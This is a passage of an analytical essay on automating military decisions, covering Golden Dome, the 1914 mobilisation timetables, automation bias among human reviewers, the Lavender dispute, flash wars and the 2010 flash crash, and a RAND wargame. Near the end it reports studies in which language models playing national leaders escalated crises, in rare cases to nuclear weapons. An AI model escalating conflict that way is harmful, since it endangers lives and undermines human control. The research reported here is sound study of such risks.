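General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that AI would be needed to combine the sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, carry out the shot and assess the damage. Operators would choose how much to automate, "from none to fully automated", and would automate more as the fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. In September he added that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, ask who decides that the threat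 has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the increase in automation.

Surprise attacks are an even harder problem for this plan because they would arrive while the controls were still on their peacetime setting. Guetlein has said that Golden Dome will give priority to stopping attacks by rogue states and "coercive decapitation" attacks, meaning surprise attacks on national leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Unless the space-based interceptors can fire without approval in peacetime, when nearly every rocket launch in the world is harmless, they will probably react too late to a surprise attack. Interceptors that target the warheads later, while the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, leave time for a person to decide, although decoys make those warheads harder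 to hit.

So far there is little evidence that the automation would work. The programme's first large tests, in 2026, checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Contractors had tested parts of the space-based interceptors only on the ground, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027. In January 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency had overestimated the readiness of technology for tracking missiles from space (Briseño, *Missile Detection System Readiness Miscalculated, GAO Says*, 2026).

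The Pentagon refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, so CBO had to invent a design. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that this design would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Its 7,800 space-based interceptors could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. CBO also concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Guetlein replied that CBO was "not estimating what I'm building", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. He may be right, but outsiders can't check while the design is secret.

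Missile defences have recently saved hundreds or thousands of lives in the war in the Middle East, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. Those defences mostly faced shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads, and a city can survive a few that get through. The American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles "provides decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect". A boost-phase defence would also have to be nearly perfect at not shooting down harmless rockets.

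Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest learning from Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. Officials wrote the rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches. This model is sensible for sirens because a false alarm sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. An interceptor that destroys another country's crewed spacecraft does far more harm, and Golden Dome will not have thousands of real attacks to learn from.

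### July 1914: did the timetables decide?

Historians have argued for decades about whether military plans once took a decision like this away from leaders. In 1914 the great powers of continental Europe had detailed timetables for calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by train. A. J. P. Taylor wrote in *The First World War* (1963) that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he developed the argument in *War by Timetable* (1969).

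Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to defeat France before Russia had assembled its army. Once Russia began to mobilise, every day of delay weakened the plan. The German army also could not assemble and wait, because the plan required troops to enter Luxembourg and Belgium almost at once to seize railways and the fortress city of Liège. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and declared war on it on 1 August.

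That afternoon Kaiser Wilhelm II received a telegram suggesting that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser still ordered a halt at the Luxembourg border, but a few soldiers had already crossed it. Late that night, after learning that the telegram was based on a misunderstanding, he let the advance go ahead.

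Marc Trachtenberg rejected Taylor's account in *History and Strategy* (1991), arguing that political leaders understood what mobilisation meant and were free to refuse it. The tsar had approved general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it the same evening. When he approved it again the next day, he and his foreign minister knew that it would very probably lead to war with Germany. They went ahead because they had come to believe that war was unavoidable and did not want to fight it unprepared.

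The cancelled order and the halt at the border are good evidence for Trachtenberg's view because they show that leaders could still stop the armies. But those leaders had few other plans to choose from. In 1913, Germany's general staff stopped updating its plan for a war mainly against Russia, so Moltke had no such plan ready when the Kaiser asked for one.

A plan that machines carry out could limit leaders in the same way, because it contains only the options that someone prepared. It also threatens the two conditions that kept leaders free in Trachtenberg's account. First, they broadly understood their plans, although the historian Gerhard Ritter concluded that the German chancellor did not learn of the planned attack on Liège until 31 July 1914. If nobody can predict how the software will react to the enemy's moves, a president who activates an automated plan may understand it less well,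 and so may the officers who briefed the president. Second, they had time. The tsar could change his mind over an evening because mobilisation took days, but a plan that machines execute in minutes would be over before he could reconsider.

Planners can avoid some of this. Russia's mobilised army could have waited behind its own border for weeks, while Germany's plan went from mobilisation to invasion without a pause. Developers can build similar pauses into software, so that it stops until a person tells it to continue, if commanders ask for them before the crisis.

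### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Russia's leaders mobilised partly because they expected war anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such expectations can cause the war that both sides fear. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

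In a simple model, a country loses nothing in peace, *a* in a war that it starts, and *b* in a war that its enemy starts, where *b* is larger because surprise helps the attacker. If the country thinks that the enemy will attack with probability *s*, its expected loss from waiting is *s* × *b*, so attacking looks better once *s* is above *a*/*b*. With *a* at 60 and *b* at 100, that threshold is 60 per cent. If fast automated strikes make surprise more decisive, so that *a* falls to 30 and *b* rises to 150, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. The enemy can do the same calculation, and it has more reason to attack when it sees that the country's threshold is low.

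Schelling also argued that a country that fears surprise will react to weaker signals from its warning systems, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its enemy then has a reason to react to weaker signals too. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he called the advantage of haste the "greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces".

Automation can also make preparations for war harder to see. In 1914 mobilisation filled the railways for days, so quiet stations offered some reassurance that no attack was imminent. Changing a setting in a command system takes seconds, and satellites cannot photograph it. Simonetti and Tripodi add that leaders may find pre-emptive war more appealing if machines seem to remove the risk to their own troops.

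Speed can also reduce the fear of surprise if it protects forces from a first strike. In the example above, a defence that cut *b* from 100 to 75 would raise the threshold from 60 to 80 per cent. Trump's order lists protecting America's ability to retaliate among Golden Dome's aims. But Russia and China have grounds for worry even if the United States plans no first strike, because a shield too weak to stop all their missiles might still stop the few that survived an American attack. The American Physical Society recognises that some people may value a limited defence for helping a pre-emptive attack.

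### Interception and opening strikes

Defenders have the strongest case for speed, because the attacker chooses when they have to act. A mistaken shot often wastes only an interceptor, unless airliners are nearby. The risk is much greater when interceptors hit rockets over another country's territory in peacetime, because a mistake there can start the war the defence was supposed to prevent.

A government that starts a war chooses when it begins. It has usually had weeks or months to prepare, so it creates most of its own time pressure. Staff can recheck every target file before the first launch and have people approve the fixed targets one by one. If that takes longer than planned, the government can often postpone the attack. It may lose the advantage of surprise, but that is a weaker reason to skip a check than an incoming missile.

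Mobile missile launchers fall between these cases. Destroying one that is about to fire can save as many lives as intercepting its missile, and the chance may last only minutes. But the strike lands on the ground, where civilians may be nearby, and an enemy that has not yet decided to fire will take it as the start of a war. Before fighting has begun, a force could reasonably automate the search for launchers and still require a person to approve each strike, accepting that some launchers will fire before the strike is approved.

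## Can human supervisors catch the errors in time?

Requiring a person to approve each strike makes a force safer only if that person stops some of the mistaken ones. The critics' third premise is that people often can't. A supervisor needs five things to catch an error:

- Time to examine the case and stop the action. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.
- Independent information, from a source that doesn't share the machine's mistake. Pentagon investigators reportedly named outdated imagery and excessive reliance on Maven among the causes of a strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. A reviewer who looks at the same old picture will probably make the same mistake.
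- Skill to interpret the information. A sailor on USS Vincennes had the right altitudes on his display and still reported that a climbing airliner was descending.
- Authority to refuse. The Vincennes officer who called out that the aircraft might be an airliner could only hope that his captain would listen.
- A reason to doubt. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his satellite alarm partly because he knew that the system was new.

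A supervisor who lacks any one of these five conditions will usually miss the error. If each is present in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five are present in only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If the supervisor has independent information in only 10 per cent of cases, the figure falls to 7 per cent, and longer reviews or better training can't raise it above 10 per cent.

### How long can a team spend on each target?

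Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a war. The time available for each target is the number of teams multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. The table assumes that one team reviews each target, teams take no breaks, and the work arrives evenly. A team that works 24 hours a day needs relief crews.

| Teams | Length of review | Hours worked per day | Time per target |
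|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 1 day | 24 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 1 day | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 1 | 5 days | 12 | just under 4 minutes |
| 20 | 5 days | 12 | 72 minutes |

Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on the targets. If nine in ten need a ten-minute check and the tenth needs two hours, because someone has to find the analyst who wrote the file, the average is 21 minutes. Twenty teams could manage that if they worked around the clock, but not if they worked 12 hours. Even teams working around the clock would struggle if 300 of the targets came up in the first two hours, because each would get eight minutes.

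A review lasting several days also leaves time to get new satellite pictures. A picture may take hours to arrive, and a team that has five days can request one and work on other targets in the meantime. With 72 minutes per target, two teams could each review every target independently. But the earliest reviews will be several days old when the war starts, so someone still has to check for recent changes.

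Software can also reduce the time available to check each target by reducing the number of people working on it. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each group worked around the clock and handled 1,000 targets a day, the larger one would have 48 hours of human work per target and the smaller one 29 minutes. Most of the 2,000 were support staff who didn't approve strikes, but some of them presumably handled information that would have revealed a mistake.

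### How often do people follow wrong advice?

People may not disagree with the machine when they should, even if they have time to check. The most direct military evidence is the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians had all attended university and, like nearly all the cadets, were 25 or younger.

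Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

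The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they have a different denominator. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are cases of following wrong advice as a share of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates use only trials with wrong advice. If about half the trials had wrong advice, the rates would be 7.8 per cent for cadets (20 of 258 trials) and 18 per cent for civilians (143 of 796), close to the adjusted estimates. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex,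 practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, but this apparently made little difference.

The higher rates are more relevant to judging supervision, but they don't measure the share of errors that a supervisor would let through. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone changed an answer, so they didn't count cases where a participant had already made the same mistake as the machine. In a war, the wrong aircraft would still be shot down in those cases.

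The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret, because a rejection rate of roughly nine in ten is hard to believe. The count appears to include participants who had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers warn that participants may have kept an answer because they were confident in it rather than because they distrusted the algorithm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

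Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets' result is encouraging, because a supervisor should respond to this kind of information.

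The study doesn't show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent. They volunteered for the survey, and they came from one country. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. As the researchers point out, recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but people's willingness to trust an AI adviser may well have changed between the two surveys.

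The experiment also left out much of what makes supervision difficult. Participants always received advice before they could reconsider, so the researchers couldn't test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. No participant was under fire or had been awake all night. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, and the reward was a small amount of course credit. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first.

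### Does knowing more about AI help?

The civilians came from an earlier, larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

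Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators trust the machine more. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the machine rather than mistakes. Few people had high scores, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment also compared different people, so it doesn't show how a course would affect someone who took it.

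People relied on advice more when the task was harder and when they had done worse in practice. This is reasonable, but it means a supervisor is most likely to defer to the machine when it may also perform poorly.

### Which errors do reviewers miss?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of AI, cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people that is closer to the work of someone approving a list. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

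Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 per cent of errors where the figure was in the right place but didn't follow the rules for what to count. Similarly, a targeting officer can't find the mistake by comparing the proposal with the file if the coordinates match and the picture shows the right building, but the building is no longer a military site.

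Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the others but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. In targeting, however, the two mistakes are not equally harmful. A system that lets an officer approve a target with one click but requires a written justification for rejecting it would also push the officer toward approving.

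Two of the results suggest that an army may need to do more than tell people to be vigilant. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect, although it was under a pound. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than people who saw three right ones. General attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical participants caught more errors, but also rejected more correct suggestions.

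These participants were paid online volunteers reading accounting tables, and experts may do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through an online platform where workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias.

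Automated advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts assessed tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to reverse a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and to correct a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more common, but it apparently made the resulting errors larger. More time would therefore probably make the errors smaller, but the bias would remain.

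Better software doesn't necessarily solve this problem either. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. To use invented figures, suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the mistakes. Eight wrong targets get through. If engineers halve the error rate but reviewers become so trusting that they catch only 10 per cent of the mistakes, nine get through. An improvement in the software will often outweigh the loss of vigilance, but a force that cuts reviewers' time because a new model is more accurate may lose the benefit.

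### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about how long officers spend reviewing a machine's recommendations concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024 that it had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to a summary of his account in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen each person or examining the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. Israel had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

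The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description. It told the Guardian, which had also published the accounts, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

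Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. The officers spoke anonymously and may have described only their own units, or only the last of several checks. The army has an interest in defending itself, and a directive shows what analysts were supposed to do but doesn't establish how long they took. Opinio Juris (2024), a blog on international law, noted that the army did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

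An officer quoted by two US Army War College professors, Hill and Gerras, recalled spending 20 seconds on each of "dozens" of targets a day. At that pace, 60 targets would take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. If the account is accurate, the number of targets doesn't fully explain the haste. The officer may have had other duties, but somebody had decided to give this one very little time.

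More time would not have helped much with the check the officer described. Suppose Lavender wrongly marked 100 people, 90 of them men. Confirming that each target was male would catch ten mistakes, whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. To catch the other 90, the officer would have needed other evidence about whether each man belonged to Hamas.

If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, responsibility lies higher up the chain of command. An officer who follows an instruction to accept a known error rate isn't showing automation bias, and training that officer to be more sceptical would help little. +972 Magazine, which first published Abraham's report, also stressed that the weapons were not fully autonomous and that people authorised the strikes. The critics and the more sympathetic researchers therefore partly agree that commanders' choices matter more than the software.

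### Could a human check make things worse?

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. None of the five witnesses represented the armed forces, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how targeting staff work.

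Hill and Gerras share the witnesses' doubt about human approval but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* is named after an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they eat some of the chocolates and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

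Hill and Gerras expect officers in a fast, AI-enabled kill chain to behave in much the same way. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs three minutes to review each. The officer can review 20 an hour, so after six hours 240 targets are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 hours for review. By then the target may have moved, and a delayed decision can disrupt other decisions that depend on it.

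They describe three ways officers might clear the backlog. Officers could approve many recommendations at once without knowing much about each, or accept recommendations without following the review procedure. They could also change the system's settings without permission, for example by showing themselves less information or letting the software decide more cases alone. Each workaround hides the loss of control from commanders, who still believe a person is checking every target. The changes can also interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody planned, as in Perrow's normal accidents.

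Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that can decide to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a rushed officer with an AI assistant. They also warn about pairing people with AI, citing research in which people judged job applicants to be less human after learning that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them.

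Their account of how overloaded people behave is plausible, and the officers' statements about Lavender fit it. But they present no trial showing that a kill chain works better without a human reviewer, and removing an overloaded reviewer doesn't correct the errors the reviewer was missing. Removing the reviewer may at least make commanders more honest, because a commander who knows that nobody is checking the targets has a reason to demand better software or approve fewer strikes.

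The argument also assumes that decisions arrive at a fixed rate. That is reasonable for incoming missiles, but a force working through its own target list can slow down or add more reviewers. Hill and Gerras therefore have a strong case against asking an officer to approve every interception, but a much weaker one against having people review planned strikes.

### When is supervision a real check?

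In missile defence, a supervisor with ten seconds to decide can't identify each object, so approving each shot would be a formality. But the supervisor can still provide a real check by monitoring whether the conditions for automatic fire hold and turning it off when airliners enter the area.

Supervision of planned strikes is a real check when reviewers can obtain evidence that the software didn't use, have time to examine it, and can reject a target as easily as approve it. If they can only compare a proposal with the file that produced it, their review is a formality. Rank and legal responsibility don't change this, because neither helps a reviewer who sees only the software's summary find a wrong database entry.

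Armed forces can measure how many errors their reviewers catch. They can put targets they know to be wrong into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from striking them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 120 out of 200, they catch about 60 per cent of such errors, give or take 7 points. The planted errors have to include plausible ones, such as a clinic in a former barracks, because reviewers who catch every misplaced digit may still miss most of the plausible ones. The test also has to run at wartime speed, because a catch rate measured at a slower pace doesn't reliably predict how many errors reviewers will catch in a war.

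Approval records can also show whether reviewers are missing errors. If a careful audit finds that 2 per cent of a force's target files are wrong, reviewers who approve 1,000 targets without rejecting any have probably missed about 20 mistakes.

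## Could automated forces escalate a war that nobody ordered?

Checking each target can catch one side's mistakes, but it does little to stop fighting that grows because both sides' systems work as designed. Suppose two navies have programmed their drones to fire back when fired on. One stray shot draws a reply, the reply draws another, and a hundred drones may be fighting before either captain has read the first alert. A flash war is fighting that starts or grows because automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in.

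Scharre warned in his Foreign Policy essay *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that accidents between automated forces could make a conflict escalate out of control. He compared these forces with trading programs, which react within microseconds and have made prices collapse in minutes. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but Scharre pointed out that battlefields have nothing similar. In 2021, CNAS, the Washington think tank where he works, added that competition might push countries to hand control to machines anyway, and that a war fought at this pace could be much harder to end.

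### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. These contracts, called E-minis, track the share prices of 500 large American companies. The company left the sale to a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

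That afternoon, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume without the plentiful buyers that high volume usually indicates in a calm market. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster, which pushed the price down further. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, according to FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

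The official figures come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. The main share indices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered to close only about 3 per cent down. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier.

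Nobody had attacked the market. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and described how traders who profit from price differences spread the shock from one market to the next within minutes. Drum (2010), a columnist for the magazine Mother Jones, found this more worrying than fraud, because regulators can at least try to police fraud.

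An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped the fall in the futures market by pausing E-mini trading for five seconds at 2.45 and 28 seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that May also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The fund's program kept selling until 2.51, by which time the market was rising. So the pause worked by interrupting other programs' reactions to the fund's selling, which was the original cause of the fall.

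The pause covered only the futures, though, and many individual shares were just entering their own crisis. Benzinga's *SEC Report* noted that the market-wide circuit breakers never triggered that day. Regulators then approved new circuit breakers that stop trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). An advisory committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short after a major news event (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

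### Where the comparison with war fails

The crash is good evidence that programs can cause serious harm together even when each one's rules are harmless on their own. It is weaker evidence about how a war would go, because markets differ from battlefields in several ways, some of which make the danger look smaller than it is and others of which make it look larger.

An exchange can stop everyone at once because all the traders use its computers. Two enemies have no shared operator that could halt both sides, and each would suspect the other of using a pause to reload. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades of 6 May after the market had closed, but the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. Falling prices eventually attract bargain hunters, who slow the fall. Military losses may instead invite further attacks, since a navy that has lost half its drones can look like an easier target.

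On the other hand, a trade takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, whereas a weapon has to travel to its target and a force can run out of weapons. Thousands of trading programs were also connected to the same market, while an army's software can respond to the other side's actions only if its sensors detect them.

### When does a chain of replies grow?

A simple model can separate the size of the replies from their speed. If the first action has size 1 and each reply is *k* times the size of the action it answers, the *n*th reply has size *kⁿ*.

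If *k* is 1.2, each reply is only a fifth stronger than the action it answers, but the 26th reply is about 114 times as strong as the first action. How long this takes depends entirely on the time between replies.

| Time between replies | Time for a hundredfold increase | Size of the latest action after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 26 seconds | Far beyond a hundredfold, unless the weapons run out |
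| 1 minute | 26 minutes | About 6 times the first |
| 10 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes | 1.2 times the first |

Suppose officers need ten minutes to notice what is happening, reach someone with authority and order a halt. If the automated forces reply to each other every ten minutes, the officers have to deal with a single slightly excessive response. If the forces follow the same rule but reply every second, the halt comes after about 600 replies, which is too late.

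If *k* is below 1, speed matters much less, because the exchange dies out and faster replies would only end it sooner. With *k* at 0.8, the 26th reply is 0.3 per cent of the size of the first action. However long the exchange lasts, the total of all the actions can't exceed 1/(1 − *k*) times the first action, which is five times when *k* is 0.8.

If one side answers with *a* times the force of the last action and the other with *b* times, force grows when *a* × *b* is above 1. One side can therefore stop the growth on its own if it responds with enough restraint. Against an opponent with a factor of 1.2, it would have to keep its own factor below about 0.83.

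A factor of 1.2 can arise unintentionally. Suppose both sides program their software to respond in exact proportion, but both overestimate the harm from each attack by 20 per cent because their programmers thought it prudent to assume the worst when sensor data are unclear. Each side would believe it was only matching the other, but the fighting would grow as fast as in the table.

The model leaves out a lot. Real responses often jump from one type of weapon to another, the factor can change as losses mount, and weapons run out. If each side has 500 drones and the first action uses one, both will have used them all within half a minute at one second per step.

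Phalanx and Patriot, which are already fielded, shoot at an incoming missile and don't attack whoever launched it, so a successful interception gives the enemy little to retaliate for. A chain of automated retaliation needs systems with authority to strike back. Even so, defensive systems can provoke a reply, as when an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery in 2003. That exchange ended after one step, partly because a person made the decision on one side.

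### Flight times and mobilisation

Sceptics of flash war argue that most weapons are too slow for it. If a cruise missile takes an hour to arrive, and the other side responds only after being hit, each step of escalation takes at least an hour. Troops and ships take days or weeks to assemble, so only forces already within reach of each other could take part in the first minutes. A country also gains little by responding to a nuclear attack before the missiles land, unless its policy is to launch on warning.

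On this view, a flash war is most likely where people take longer to decide on an attack than the weapons take to carry it out, because automating the decision then makes each step much faster. Cyber operations are the clearest case, since an attack on a network can arrive almost instantly and a defender's software can counter-attack just as fast. Jamming, lasers and drones fighting at close range are similar.

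A fast exchange between automated systems can make a slower war more likely, even though the sceptics are right that flight times rule out a world war in 26 seconds. Suppose that two countries' cyber defences attack each other's networks for five minutes, and one of them disables a computer that also carries nuclear warnings. The country that loses the computer may conclude that its enemy is preparing a first strike. Its leaders then have hours to respond, but they are responding to an attack that nobody ordered and that the other government may not yet know about.

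A RAND study for the US Air Force found much the same pattern for new technologies in general. It concluded that one technology rarely causes deterrence to fail by itself, and that the risk is greatest when several together worsen older problems, such as misjudging an opponent's intentions.

### RAND's wargame with automated forces

RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government, had already simulated such a conflict with human players. Its report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and US allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, published a move-by-move summary of the game.

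The game started with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI system, which the old-fashioned ship hardly needed. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises with their missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

On its AI's advice, China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, a move the American players could see no point in. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died before Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board. China then fired missiles at their fleets, causing damage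 and casualties. The fleets withdrew, China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The published sequence of moves supports a slightly different lesson, because people made the first lethal move, after several rounds of provocation. Automation seems to have mattered mainly because it made both sides' actions harder to interpret. The American players couldn't tell what the one-ship blockade was for. China may have considered attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft low-risk because they killed no one, but its opponents eventually responded by killing a crew.

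RAND also compared who made the decisions with who was physically present. It judged escalation least likely when people made most of the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese approach. The opposite arrangement, which China was closer to, was the most dangerous because machines made quick decisions that put human lives at risk. But the safer arrangement had a drawback, as Japan and the United States spent most of the game reacting to Chinese moves.

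As the Sasakawa Peace Foundation acknowledges, the result of a wargame depends on who plays it. One game can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but not how likely it is. RAND also predicted that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Researchers have since tested part of this prediction by having AI models play the leaders.

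### Language models in charge of countries

An early, much-cited test of this kind, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. They had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each play all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained on people's ratings of its answers, a step that usually makes a model more helpful and less harmful.

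In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of this experiment to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They deliberately chose a small model with little safety training, Mistral-7B. Each action had a score, from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. The table gives the average score over ten runs of each version.

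| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, high randomness | 6.37 | |
| With a 50-word summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | −8% |
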